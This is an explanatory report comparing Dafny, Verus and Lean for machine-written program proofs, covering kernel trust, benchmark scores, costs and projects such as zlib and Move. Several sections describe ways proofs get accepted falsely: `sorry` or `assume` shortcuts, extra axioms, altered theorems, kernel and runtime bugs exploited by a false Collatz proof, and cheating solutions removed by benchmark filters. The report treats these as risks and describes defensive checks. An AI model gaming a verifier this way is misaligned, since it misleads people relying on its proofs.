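Something similar has happened with a weaker check than a kernel. In 2025 the AI company DeepSeek published machine-written Lean proofs that contained a hidden gap. In a discussion on the Lean forum (Rute and Kudryashov, 2025), Kudryashov said he thought the company hadn't compiled the final proofs in the normal way, which would have exposed the gap. He added that the checks on Lean's own mathematics library work well as long as nobody tries to fool them.

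In the 2026 kernel cases, nobody reported a model exploiting a kernel bug unasked while trying to prove a theorem. Most of the finders were looking for bugs, but their success shows that current models can find faults that years of ordinary use had missed. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether a false Lean proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year. The Collatz proof did not, because reviewers who read it, including the AI model Claude, recognized the cheat.

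On the solver-backed route, a model searching for a proof can also run into solver bugs. Each annotation it tries changes the formulas that Z3 receives, and fuzzers have found many solver bugs by altering ordinary formulas. Normally no second tool rechecks Z3's answer. By contrast, the Collatz proof could reach the kernel bug only through metaprogramming, meaning code that calls Lean's internals directly, so a pipeline that accepted only ordinary proof scripts would have blocked it.

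### Skipped proofs and extra axioms

A model can get an unproved theorem accepted without exploiting a bug if the pipeline lets it assume what it was supposed to prove. In Lean, the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean turns it into an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, and the kernel then correctly accepts everything that follows from it. The kernel's acceptance is therefore an incomplete test unless someone also checks which axioms the proof uses.

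The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, whatever the model's purpose, and sets out four levels of checking:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem, given everything in the file and its imports |
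| List of axioms | Exposes unfinished proofs in earlier theorems and any custom axioms |
| lean4checker | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that code added without a check |
| comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox, then compares the proved theorem with a statement the user wrote separately |

Comparator matters most for machine-written proofs, because it also detects when a model has changed the theorem. Its configuration file lists the theorems to prove and the axioms a proof may use. The sample file on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator can run nanoda as well as the official kernel, but the sample file leaves that option off. A buyer should turn it on, because two of the five bugs listed in August could make comparator accept an invalid proof when it ran only the official kernel. SafeVerify, another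 tool on Reservoir, makes a similar comparison and enforces the same three axioms.

This strictness complicates some software proofs. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic handles fixed-width machine integers, which are common in cryptography and systems code. It saves time by running compiled Lean code and accepting the result, which adds the compiler to the trusted base and a corresponding axiom to the list. According to the manual, such uses are generally trustworthy when they come from a well-reviewed tactic, but external checkers can't recheck them. A buyer must either allow the extra axiom or have the model find another proof.

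An incident in September 2026 shows why the axiom list matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short, nonsensical proof. Lean displayed check marks for it, but the proof's list of axioms reveals that something is wrong. The security company found the underlying fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in a low-level string function in Lean's runtime, outside the kernel.

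SMT-backed verifiers need the same kind of audit. An `assume` statement in Dafny makes the verifier accept a formula without proof, and a false assumption can make everything after it provable. Dafny has an `audit` command that reports such assumptions, and Verus has an option that forbids them. Audits take little work with either a kernel or an SMT-backed verifier, so they give little reason to prefer a kernel, but neither tool provides much protection in a pipeline without them.

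### Errors that neither route catches

The Lean version of the zlib compression library, which de Moura cites as a success for AI, shows how much a correct theorem can leave out. Its main theorem states that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. A library that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy this theorem, though the project ran zlib's test suite, which rules that out. The theorem covers only files that the library itself compressed, so it doesn't apply to a damaged file or one that an attacker designed to exhaust the machine's memory.

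Later testing of the verified code found both kinds of gap. One was a denial-of-service vulnerability in a part of the program that had no specification. The other was a memory error in Lean's C++ runtime, which the proof assumes is correct.

Older systems show a similar pattern. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems, one verified in Dafny and two in Coq. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the routines that send messages and write files. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. A smaller kernel wouldn't have prevented a wrong assumption about the network.

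A formal model of the hardware also has limits. Kraken, the Lean model of the x64 processor, is designed for sequential programs that use common registers and memory. A proof based on it doesn't establish how the code behaves when several processors share memory, or whether the code's running time reveals a secret key.

### How large the trust advantage is

No source gives a reliable value for q on either route, and bug counts can't be used to estimate it, partly because more people test Z3 than test a small verifier. But invented numbers can show how the shared errors affect the choice.

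Suppose that 1 verified procedure in 100 is wrong because of its specification or the code around it, that the verifier and solver let through 1 wrong procedure in 10,000, and that the kernel lets through 1 in 100,000. Moving to the kernel then lowers the total risk from 1.01% to 1.001%, or 9 fewer failures per 100,000 procedures. Errors in the specification and surrounding code are equally common on both routes, so they don't affect this difference. At the earlier cost gap of $73.75 per procedure, the kernel is worth the extra money if a failure would cost more than about $819,000.

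However, a specification review that caught a tenth of the shared errors would remove 1 failure in 1,000, about eleven times as many as the kernel removes. The buyer should probably pay for that review first, unless failures are extremely expensive or the specification has already been carefully reviewed.

The evidence supports a real but limited advantage for the kernel. The advantage is smallest for Rust code, where Lean removes the need to trust Z3 but requires its own translator, and largest for foundational proofs, which also remove the translator and the compiler from the trusted base. Machine-written proofs strengthen the case for a kernel, because a model's search may find solver faults that people would miss, and a second, independent checker can recheck a kernel-checked proof. To get that benefit, the pipeline has to set the theorem in advance, restrict the axioms and keep both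 kernels up to date. Some solvers can also produce certificates for a separate program to check, which would remove the solver from the trusted base and reduce the kernel's advantage.

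## How often models find proofs in Dafny, Verus and Lean

The cost of a model-written proof depends on how often the model succeeds. Benchmarks report a *success rate*, the share of tasks for which the model produces output the verifier accepts within a fixed number of attempts. In 2025, success rates were far higher in Dafny than in Verus or Lean, which favoured using a solver-backed tool. By October 2026, the strongest models could prove almost every benchmark theorem about a single small program in Lean, and a smaller test in Verus gave a similar result. For programs of that size, the success rate is no longer a strong reason to choose a solver over Lean.

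### Lean and Verus on the same Rust programs

The closest recent comparison uses VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with a Verus specification, a working solution and a Verus proof. In the proof task, a model receives the specification and the code and must add the annotations Verus needs to accept the program. When VeriContest appeared in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 13.95% of the problems, with one attempt at each and no chance to revise.

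In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported Lean proofs for every problem in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. Their company, Asymptotic, makes Rust-Prover, the Lean-based tool in the test. They translated the specifications and the Rust code into Lean with a modified version of Aeneas. Some problems needed several theorems, which brought the total to 1,325, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The model could run Lean freely while it worked and could submit each proof up to 40 times for an official check, which rejected any change to the theorem and any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The first submission passed for 71% of the theorems, and no theorem needed more than seven submissions.

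Much of the improvement on 13.95% had nothing to do with Lean. The team also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowing ten attempts at each. It proved 49 of them. Of those 50 problems, 47 are also in the Lean set:

| | Lean | Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 65 theorems from 47 problems | 50 problems |
| Proved | 65 | 49 |
| Accepted at the first check | 50 (77%) | 18 (36%) |
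| Median time | 8.8 minutes per theorem | 6.1 minutes per problem |

Opus 5.5 solved 36% of these problems on its first attempt, more than twice GPT-5.5's success rate on the whole benchmark. With nine more attempts, it solved 98%. A newer model and the chance to revise therefore explain most of the jump from GPT-5.5's rate to 98%.

The test doesn't show which tool is easier for a model. In Lean, the model had worked examples, an English description of each problem and access to other accepted proofs, and it could test proofs before submitting them. In Verus, it had only the specification, the code and the error messages. However, the Verus reference proofs had been public since May, before Opus 5.5 came out, so the model may have been trained on them. That could have helped a little in Lean too. For a function that reverses the digits of an integer, the Lean proof uses essentially the same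 loop invariant as the published Verus proof.

The Lean route also needed preparation that Verus did not. For 27 of the 1,007 problems, the team had to rewrite part of the code or specification before the translation worked. In two of these, they replaced Rust's standard hash tables with vectors because the translated hash tables would have added axioms to the proof. Production Rust uses more of the language than competition programs do, so a buyer would probably need more of these rewrites.

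### What a proof now costs

The Lean run cost $1,792 at list prices, or $1.78 per problem. The most expensive proof cost $5.67. The Verus test averaged $1.12 per proof, even though its 50 problems had the longest reference proofs, so Verus looks cheaper. Both averages are far below the hypothetical $80 and $6.25 used earlier to illustrate the cost formula.

At these prices, the extra cost of a kernel-checked proof is small in absolute terms. Suppose Lean costs $5 more per problem and the kernel lowers the chance of a false verdict by 1 in 10,000. The extra $5 is then worth spending if a failure would cost more than $50,000. If the kernel lowers the chance by only 1 in a million, the threshold is $5 million. These figures leave out translation, rechecking and upkeep, and they apply only to programs about as small as a competition solution.

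Trying a cheap model first can lower the cost further. Serbanuta and colleagues repeated the whole run with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model they tested, and passed its failures to Opus 5.5. Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus proved the other 179, for a recorded total of $643. Some of Luna's sessions left no usage record, so the true total was somewhat higher. The 179 theorems that Luna failed to prove cost about 9% more than if Opus had attempted them from the start. The earlier formula assumes that a person takes over each failed task at $1,000, so the cheap model's failures matter much less if a stronger model can take over for a few dollars instead.

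Cheap models also sometimes give up too early. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up on each of the ten most expensive theorems from the Luna run within about two minutes, but it proved all ten at its two highest settings. A pipeline therefore shouldn't treat a model giving up as evidence that a theorem is false unless the model also supplies a counterexample.

Models have improved quickly from one generation to the next. In a sample of ten theorems, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at four of its five effort settings.

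### Other results from 2026

The VeriContest result comes from a company testing its own product, but academic benchmarks point the same way. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, tested a system called CoCo-Prover on three sets of Lean tasks. CLEVER and Verina mostly contain introductory programming problems, while AlgoVeri contains textbook algorithms. The table gives the range of scores across three models (GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), first in each developer's ordinary coding agent and then in CoCo-Prover:

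| Benchmark | Tasks | Ordinary coding agent | CoCo-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 161 | 79–94% | 97–100% |
| Verina | 189 | 58–88% | 98–100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 68–79% | 81–94% |

In all three sets, the model received finished code and had to write only the proof. With GPT-5.6-Terra, CoCo-Prover cost about 62 cents per solved task on CLEVER and $1.30 on Verina.

VeriSoftBench is closer to working software because its 500 tasks come from existing Lean verification projects and depend on those projects' own definitions. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that on a 100-task subset, Claude Code with Opus 5 solved 99 tasks at low effort and all 100 at a much higher setting, with up to eight attempts per task.

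Dafny scores are also high on older tasks. In DafnyBench, a model must restore the annotations removed from 782 existing Dafny programs. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 725 successes, or 92.7%, with Gemini-3.1-Pro. DafnyPro, which keeps a model from changing the program's logic, had previously reached 86.2%.

None of these tests ran a model on the same tasks in both Dafny and Lean. The two benchmarks that did are older and their scores are out of date, but they help explain why success rates in the two languages once seemed so far apart.

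### The vericoding benchmark of 2025

In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, the largest comparison of Dafny, Verus and Lean. "Vericoding" is their word for generating a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. Nine models each had five attempts at the majority of tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. A script rejected known tricks, such as assuming something false or leaving a `sorry` in the proof.

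| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |

People usually quote the middle row, which can reflect up to 45 attempts at a task. The bottom row is more relevant to a buyer who runs one model.

The tasks differed between the three tools. The team collected them from sources in several languages and had language models translate the specifications. In a sample of solved tasks, the team judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. The mix of tasks also lowered Lean's score. About a quarter of the Lean tasks used `mvcgen`, the tactic that generates verification conditions, which was then so new that the models had seen little of it. All nine models together solved only 7.6% of them. Excluding these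 tasks, the Lean figure would have been about 33%.

The gap between the tools is still large. One source, a set of 172 Verus tasks, supplied the same number of problems for each tool, and at least one model solved 95.9% of them in Dafny, 77.9% in Verus and 44.2% in Lean. Dafny's lead in 2025 was therefore probably real under those test conditions.

The test conditions put Lean at a disadvantage. A person writing a Lean proof sees the remaining goal after every step, but Bursuc and colleagues note that their set-up gave the model information about the proof state only five times per task. In an MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks to see how much this mattered. Under the original procedure and without extended reasoning, newer models from US companies did about as well as those of 2025. Yao then let the models work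 as agents that could check their proofs repeatedly and search mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. With 50 model calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0%.

The 423 tasks are a selection, so the 95.0% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 17.9% on the full set. But the contrast within the thesis suggests that the low Lean scores of 2025 were largely due to few attempts and a lack of tools. The thesis did not rerun the Dafny or Verus tasks, so it can't show whether those scores would have risen as much.

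### AlgoVeri's matched tasks

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mismatch between tasks by using 77 classical algorithms and data structures, for which experts wrote specifications with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. These tasks are harder than most vericoding tasks because correctness depends on the whole data structure. In a red-black tree, for instance, proving that one rotation keeps the elements in order is fairly easy, but a proof of insertion must also show that the entire tree stays balanced.

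The model had to write both the algorithm and the proof, and could revise its work for up to 15 rounds (eight for GPT-5.3 Codex). A specification doesn't determine which algorithm a program uses, since bubble sort and merge sort both produce a sorted list. The team therefore added a *semantic filter*, in which a separate language model judges whether each accepted solution implements the requested algorithm. The filter removed solutions that cheated, for example with a `sorry` or a contradictory assumption, and solutions that implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as a union-find structure (which keeps track of merged groups) without the step that makes it fast.

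The table shows the share of tasks solved before and after the filter. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model. In its row, a task counts as solved if any of ten runs succeeded.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 55.8% → 40.3% | 26.0% → 24.7% | 9.1% → 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.4% → 42.9% | 14.3% → 11.7% | 23.4% → 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs | 44.2% → 28.6% | 13.0% → 10.4% | 26.0% → 14.3% |

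The filter removes some solutions for using a simpler algorithm, but their proofs may still be correct. For a buyer who cares only whether the code meets its specification, the true success rate lies between the filtered and unfiltered rates.

Dafny has the highest score in every row, but the SMT solver alone can't be the reason, because Verus uses the same solver and scores far lower. Before the filter, GPT-5.3 Codex even passed more tasks in Lean than in Verus, 18 against 11. That is weak evidence by itself, since the filter left nine in each and some of the rejected Lean solutions may have been cheats. GPT-OSS-120B still passed more tasks in Lean than in Verus after the filter, though only 11 against 8.

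### Where models got stuck

To explain the differences, Zhao and colleagues sorted Gemini-3 Flash's errors by type in each round of revision:

- In Dafny, the model fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds. After that, most failures were conditions the solver couldn't prove, so the model spent its remaining attempts on invariants and assertions.
- In Verus, syntax and type errors continued through all 15 rounds. A Verus program has to satisfy Rust's rules and Verus's own at the same time, and models have seen few examples of it.
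- In Lean, the model often cited lemmas that don't exist. When it did find a real lemma or tactic, it often failed to apply it correctly.

Some of Dafny's advantage comes from the programs it verifies. Dafny's integers have no size limit and its memory is managed automatically, so a proof never has to deal with overflow or ownership. Verus proofs have to deal with both because Verus verifies real Rust. A buyer whose product must be in Rust can't count on Dafny's higher scores. The gap between Verus and Lean was much smaller for two of the three models in the table.

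Models invent lemmas partly because they lack the right tools. An agent that can search the library can check whether a lemma exists. Syntax errors in Verus should become rarer as models see more Verus code. Both problems are easier to fix than an inability to reason about the algorithm, which may be why scores rose so quickly afterwards. For the hardest graph algorithms, though, success rates were close to zero in all three tools, and the solver did not visibly help.

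Results in mathematics also suggest that training matters more than built-in automation. Bakšys and colleagues translated problems from a set called miniF2F into Dafny, and built-in automation alone proved fewer than half of them in either Dafny or Lean. But Bursuc and colleagues report that by August 2025 Seed-Prover, a model trained to write Lean proofs, had reached 99.6% on miniF2F. They think Lean's score on software was low mostly because models had trained on mathematics rather than on programs.

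### How Goedel-Code-Prover raised the Lean score

Goedel-Code-Prover, the Lean system built by Li and colleagues, shows how much a better search can add. One of their examples is a function that receives a list in which one element appears once and every other element appears twice, and returns the single one. The system proves such a theorem in stages:

1. The model splits the goal into smaller lemmas and writes a proof that the goal follows from them. For the example, one lemma says that filtering the list for the unique element leaves a list of length one. The other says that filtering for any other element leaves two copies.
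2. Lean checks that the lemmas really imply the goal. A testing tool then tries each lemma on random inputs, and if it finds a counterexample, the system discards the whole split.
3. The system scores the split by counting logical and programming operators. The original goal has 18, and the two lemmas have 7 and 8.
4. It repeats the process on the most complex remaining goal until the budget for splitting runs out.
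5. The model writes a proof for each remaining lemma and revises it in response to Lean's error messages.

The score is one minus the ratio of the lemmas' combined difficulty to the goal's difficulty. The system combines the lemmas' difficulties with a smooth version of the maximum, so the hardest lemma counts most. In the example, the score is at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. A split that leaves one lemma as complex as the original goal scores zero, however simple the others are. The random tests in the second stage matter because a false lemma can imply anything, and the model would then try in vain to prove that lemma.

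The system uses a model with only 8 billion parameters, but it proved 62.3% of AlgoVeri's Lean theorems. None of the larger models Li and colleagues compared it with came close, even with 128 attempts per theorem. On Verina, Gemini-3 Flash proved 19.6% of the theorems without splitting them into lemmas, and 54.4% when GPT-5.2-Pro supplied the lemmas.

The 62.3% in Lean is not directly comparable with the 42.9% that GPT-5.3 Codex reached in Dafny, because the tasks were different. In the original AlgoVeri test, the model had to write the algorithm as well as the proof. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the algorithms beforehand and checked them by hand, so their system only had to prove them correct. Their search was also much larger, with up to 128 rounds of splitting and 128 rounds of revision per lemma in each run, while AlgoVeri allowed 8 or 15 rounds in total. More search raised the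 success rate on Verina, where a single run proved 29.1% of the theorems and 32 parallel runs proved 68.8%. Nobody has given a Dafny system the same finished programs and a search of the same size.

Supplying the code can also make a task impossible. Random testing disproved 14 of the 77 AlgoVeri theorems in this experiment, so no prover could have scored above 82%. Yao and colleagues later exceeded 82% with programs from a newer model. On Verina, which comes with its own programs, Li and colleagues disproved 23 of the 189 theorems, but Yao and colleagues report proofs of all 189. The teams presumably used different versions of the benchmark.

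### Does Lean's feedback help models?

Li and colleagues chose Lean because it shows a model the remaining goal after each step, not just whether the proof passes or fails. De Moura gives much the same reason. The argument is plausible. If an induction fails in Lean, for example, the model can see which case is left, whereas a failed condition in Dafny may not show whether the program or an annotation is wrong.

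Lean scores in the thesis rose sharply once models could check their proofs more often, which fits this argument. But the models got more attempts and a library search at the same time, so these results don't show how much of the rise, if any, came from the goal display.

Other results show that models can succeed much more often when they revise using a solver-backed verifier's messages. In AlgoVeri, Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its Dafny success rate over 15 rounds of revision and improved steadily in Verus too. Opus 5.5 raised its Verus score on the long VeriContest problems from 18 to 49 in at most ten attempts. A verifier usually reports which assertion or invariant failed, which is much more informative than a pass or fail.

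Models also differ in how well they use feedback. GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds with every tool in AlgoVeri. Given the same total number of attempts, it did at least as well starting afresh each time as revising its earlier work.

The software around the model can matter as much as the proof language. On the VeriSoftBench subset, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks when the FORALL-LEAN-AGENT tools ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only 70 when they ran inside OpenCode, an open-source alternative. The effort setting and proof language were the same in both cases. This 30-point difference is about as large as many of the gaps between Dafny and Lean in the older benchmarks.

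The evidence therefore supports letting a model check and revise its work many times, whichever tool the buyer picks. It doesn't yet show that Lean's more detailed feedback leads to more proofs for the same money. Testing that would require running the same model and agent with the same budget on matched Dafny and Lean tasks, ideally with a second Lean run with the goal display switched off.

### When an accepted program has no real specification

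A success rate is meaningful only if the specification requires something of the program. VeriContest, AlgoVeri and the vericoding benchmark fix the specification in advance. Some pipelines let the model write the specification, which can make their acceptance rates very misleading.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing pipeline in which a model writes a Dafny program and a compiler turns it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for HumanEval, a popular set of simple coding tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The pipeline expressed its requirements as test cases, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Dafny had proved that these programs terminate and avoid certain errors, but not that they compute the right answer.

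Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification file. Unlike the 94.7% figure, this stricter count can miss good specifications, because a model may write a meaningful postcondition without using such a definition.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own pipeline, which requires each method to have at least one postcondition that refers to a definition in the specification. Even with this requirement, 11.5% of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% failed on a set of VeriContest problems. A wrong specification seems the most likely cause, but it could also be a fault in the toolchain or a bad test.

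A Lean pipeline that lets a model choose its own theorems has the same problem. When a vendor quotes an acceptance rate, a buyer should ask who wrote the specifications and what share of the verified programs failed independent tests. In the cost formula, only proofs of the intended specification should count as successes. If Dafny accepts 99% of the programs but 95% of those have no postcondition, p is at most about 5%.

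### Programs that span many files

Near-perfect scores on single functions don't carry over to whole repositories. Vero is a Lean benchmark of 43 tasks, each based on a software repository with many theorems that share definitions and lemmas. Yao and colleagues gave the model the code and specifications, so it had to write only the proofs. Ordinary coding agents solved at most three tasks. CoCo-Prover solved 26 with Gemini-3.5-Flash, 23 with GPT-5.6-Terra and 6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had proved every Verina theorem.

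Small failure rates add up across a repository. If a model has an independent 99% chance of proving each of 100 theorems, it has a 37% chance of proving them all. At 95% per theorem, that chance falls below 1%. A pipeline can retry the failed theorems, but some may depend on a lemma or invariant that the model hasn't found.

CoCo-Prover keeps a map of which theorems depend on which lemmas, so it can prove a shared lemma once and reuse it. If a lemma turns out to be false, CoCo-Prover discards only the work that relied on it. It also tries Lean's rule-based automation before calling a model. In a test on 30 smaller tasks, removing the part that proposes shared lemmas raised the cost by 42% and reduced the number of solved tasks from 30 to 27.

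Scale alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Yao and colleagues also tested 300 tasks from NTP4VC, a set of verification conditions generated from real C and Why3 programs and stated in Lean. CoCo-Prover proved between 89% and 95% of these, and an ordinary coding agent with GPT-5.6-Terra proved 85%. Each condition is a separate formula that a tool has already extracted from an annotated program, so the model doesn't have to work out how to divide up the problem, as it does in a Vero task.

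These results cover only Lean, so they can't show whether models would do better on whole repositories in Dafny or Verus. Their solvers might prove many routine steps without a model call, but the model would still have to find the invariants and shared lemmas that connect the files.

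## Projects in which AI wrote proofs for Lean, Rocq and Isabelle

A benchmark supplies the theorem to prove and usually the code, but in a real project someone also has to choose the definitions, decide what to prove and find the lemmas that connect the parts. In 2026, models did much of this work on several proof-assistant projects, and some proofs that experts expected to take months took days or weeks. But nearly all the reported time savings rely on estimates of how long people would have needed, and an expert usually still guided the work.

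### Compression software in Lean

De Moura's main example of machine-written proof is the Lean version of zlib. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, ran the experiment with Claude, without special theorem-proving tools. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Claude first wrote a readable Lean implementation, including DEFLATE, the format's core algorithm. After it passed zlib's own tests, Claude proved theorems about it. The last step, writing a faster version and proving that it behaves like the readable one, was still under way in February 2026.

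The main theorem guarantees only that decompressing the library's own compressed output returns the original data. It covers every compression level and every input smaller than 1 GiB. The size limit comes from "fuel", a counter that caps the number of steps a function can take so that it is certain to stop, and not from the zlib format. Claude chose a cap large enough to finish the proof. By June, a version shown in the Lean team's talk let the caller set the limit.

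In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer had Claude run 16 fuzzers on the library for about 19 hours and 105 million executions. They exposed the gaps described earlier but found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. This is probably mostly because Lean's design prevents most memory errors in ordinary programs, whether or not anyone proves theorems about them.

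Neither account gives the length of the proof, the time it took or its cost, and neither estimates how long a person would have needed. According to the fuzzing post, ten agents did the work.

On ImperialViolet, Langley's blog, the main theorem about the Zstandard decompressor covers a much smaller piece of code, the function that builds the decoding table. Each entry in the table, called a state, has an output symbol, a baseline and a number of bits to read. The decoder adds those bits to the baseline to find the next state. In the post's 16-state example, the symbol B has five states. Two read one bit and can each reach 2 next states, and three read two bits and can each reach 4. Together they reach 2×2 + 3×4 = 16 states without overlapping, so exactly one of B's states leads to any given next state.

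The theorem that several models proved in about 20 minutes guarantees this for every table the function builds. It also establishes the table's size and the number of states per symbol, and it rules out jumps to states that don't exist. The theorem doesn't prove that the whole decoder returns the right data. Langley confirmed that Lean accepted the proofs and that they contained no `sorry`, but did not publish the code. The code runs ten times slower than the standard zstd program.

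Langley also tried to verify machine code and gave up. Langley planned to let models optimise assembly freely and to prove each version equivalent to a Lean function, using LNSym, Amazon's model of 64-bit Arm processors. This worked for tiny functions, but neither Langley nor several models could get the method to scale. One of LNSym's own small examples needed more memory than Langley's computer had.

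### Proofs about languages and compilers

Ilya Sergey's work on Move, a language for smart contracts, produced a much larger proof, and there is a record of how long it took. Move's borrow checker rejects programs that could use a reference to data that no longer exists. For example, if a program takes a reference to field f of a record s and then overwrites s, the reference may no longer point to valid data, so the checker must reject the program.

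*Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new design for this checker. The checker labels each pair of references with a regular expression, a pattern that covers every path of fields leading from one to the other. It allows a write through a reference only if no path of one or more fields leads from that reference to another tracked reference. In the example, the path f leads from s to the other reference, so the checker rejects the write. Two references to different fields of s don't block each other, because neither leads to the other.

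The Lean proof shows that a program accepted by the checker never follows a dangling reference, never makes a write that invalidates a reference still in use and never uses a value after moving it elsewhere. In *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker*, Sergey (2026) says he built the 39,000-line Lean development with Claude Code. According to the Lean team's talk, the models were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The work took 27 working days, or more than 1,400 lines a day, according to the same talk, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, which would be roughly a fourfold speed-up.

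Sergey, whose research group builds verification tools in Lean, had to stay involved. Claude repaired broken proofs, extended existing patterns and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Reasoning about function calls alone took two days. The theorem covers a checker written in Lean, while the Sui blockchain runs separate production code. Nowacki and colleagues tested the Lean checker on programs from the Move compiler's test suite, which provides good evidence, but not proof, that it agrees with the production code.

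Estimates like "five to six months" are hard to check, because nobody did the same proof twice. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* comes closest to a measured comparison. It describes a 7,800-line correctness proof for CertiRocq, a verified compiler, that its author produced using Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in about 96 hours, with minimal human involvement. A comparable proof had taken the same author several months by hand. The two proofs were not identical, though, and experience with the earlier one may have made the later one easier.

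Claude spent a similar amount of time on a Rocq proof described by Fiducia, a programming-language project, but did not finish it. That proof also dealt with loans and borrows. Claude worked in long sessions over four days in April, sometimes with several agents in parallel. In its fourth attempt, it switched to a new, path-based representation and wrote about 1,000 lines to support it. The author judged the design sound, but the lemmas connecting it to the old representation were fragile, and Claude never produced a final proof that compiled cleanly. Models had similar trouble with connecting lemmas on the repository benchmarks.

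### The lf-lean translation

The largest claimed saving comes from Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* (February 2026), which reports two person-days of human work in place of an estimated 2.75 person-years. The task was to translate 1,276 statements from *Logical Foundations*, a textbook about reasoning formally about programs, from Rocq into Lean and to prove each translation faithful. The process has five steps:

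1. A tool named rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and generates a theorem that any faithful translation must satisfy.
2. A model writes the Lean translation.
3. An existing importer converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same system.
4. The model proves in Rocq that the two versions are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the required theorem and uses no forbidden assumptions.

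Rocq-dove treats two data types as equivalent if values can be converted from one to the other and back without losing anything. For theorems, it also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. Without that requirement, any two true theorems would be equivalent, and a model could "translate" a theorem about a compiler as 1 = 1.

Models translated 1,237 statements (97%) without help. Of the other 39, six difficult statements were holding up the remaining 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. The models needed the work in small pieces, with the earlier translations supplied, and never succeeded when they tried to translate more than nine dependencies at once. About half of the statements with 14 to 16 lines of new code were easy for the models, but none of those with 20 lines or more were.

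The 2.75 person-years are a rough estimate that allows three months for the translation and 2.5 years for the proofs. Theorem Labs based the 2.5 years on past projects such as seL4, which had a median rate of 2,558 lines per person-year, counting lines of verified program rather than lines of proof. The textbook's statements come to about 6,000 lines, which would take 2.3 years at that rate. Theorem Labs says it applied the rate to the 215,000 lines of Rocq proof, but that would give 84 years. Neither number is much of a guide to how long a person would need, because the textbook is far simpler than an operating-system kernel.

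The 15 hours also don't include the time spent building rocq-dove and the software that runs the agents. A buyer with a single codebase would have to count that time. Theorem Labs doesn't give the computing cost either, but it was probably substantial, because the models generated about 7 million lines of Rocq proof along the way.

The method is still useful beyond textbooks when a task must preserve a program's behaviour, as in translation or refactoring, because the old program can serve as the specification. A person then reviews the theorem-generating rule once instead of a new specification for every function.

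### Bringing existing Rust code into Lean

Most buyers already have code, and it is rarely in Lean. For Rust, the usual route combines two tools. Charon takes safe Rust, meaning code that doesn't use Rust's `unsafe` feature to bypass the compiler's memory checks, and converts the compiler's internal version of it into a simpler typed language. Aeneas then turns that into Lean functions without pointers or memory. It can do this because Rust's borrow checker guarantees that nothing else uses a value while a function has permission to change it. Take a Rust function that adds one to a number in place:

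```
fn add_one(x: &mut u64) { *x += 1; }
```

In Lean, this becomes a function that takes the old value and returns the new one:

```
def add_one (x : U64) : Result U64 := x + 1#u64
```

A `Result` is a normal value, a failure or a computation that never ends. Here the addition fails if x is the largest 64-bit number, so anyone proving that `add_one` succeeds must rule that out. Loops become recursive functions, and the proof must show that these functions stop.

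Hax does a similar job from an earlier stage of the Rust compiler. It relies on annotations in the Rust source and can produce F* and Rocq as well as Lean. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) notes that Hax's Lean output is less mature than its F* output, and cites an outside analysis that found places where Hax's translation differs from real Rust.

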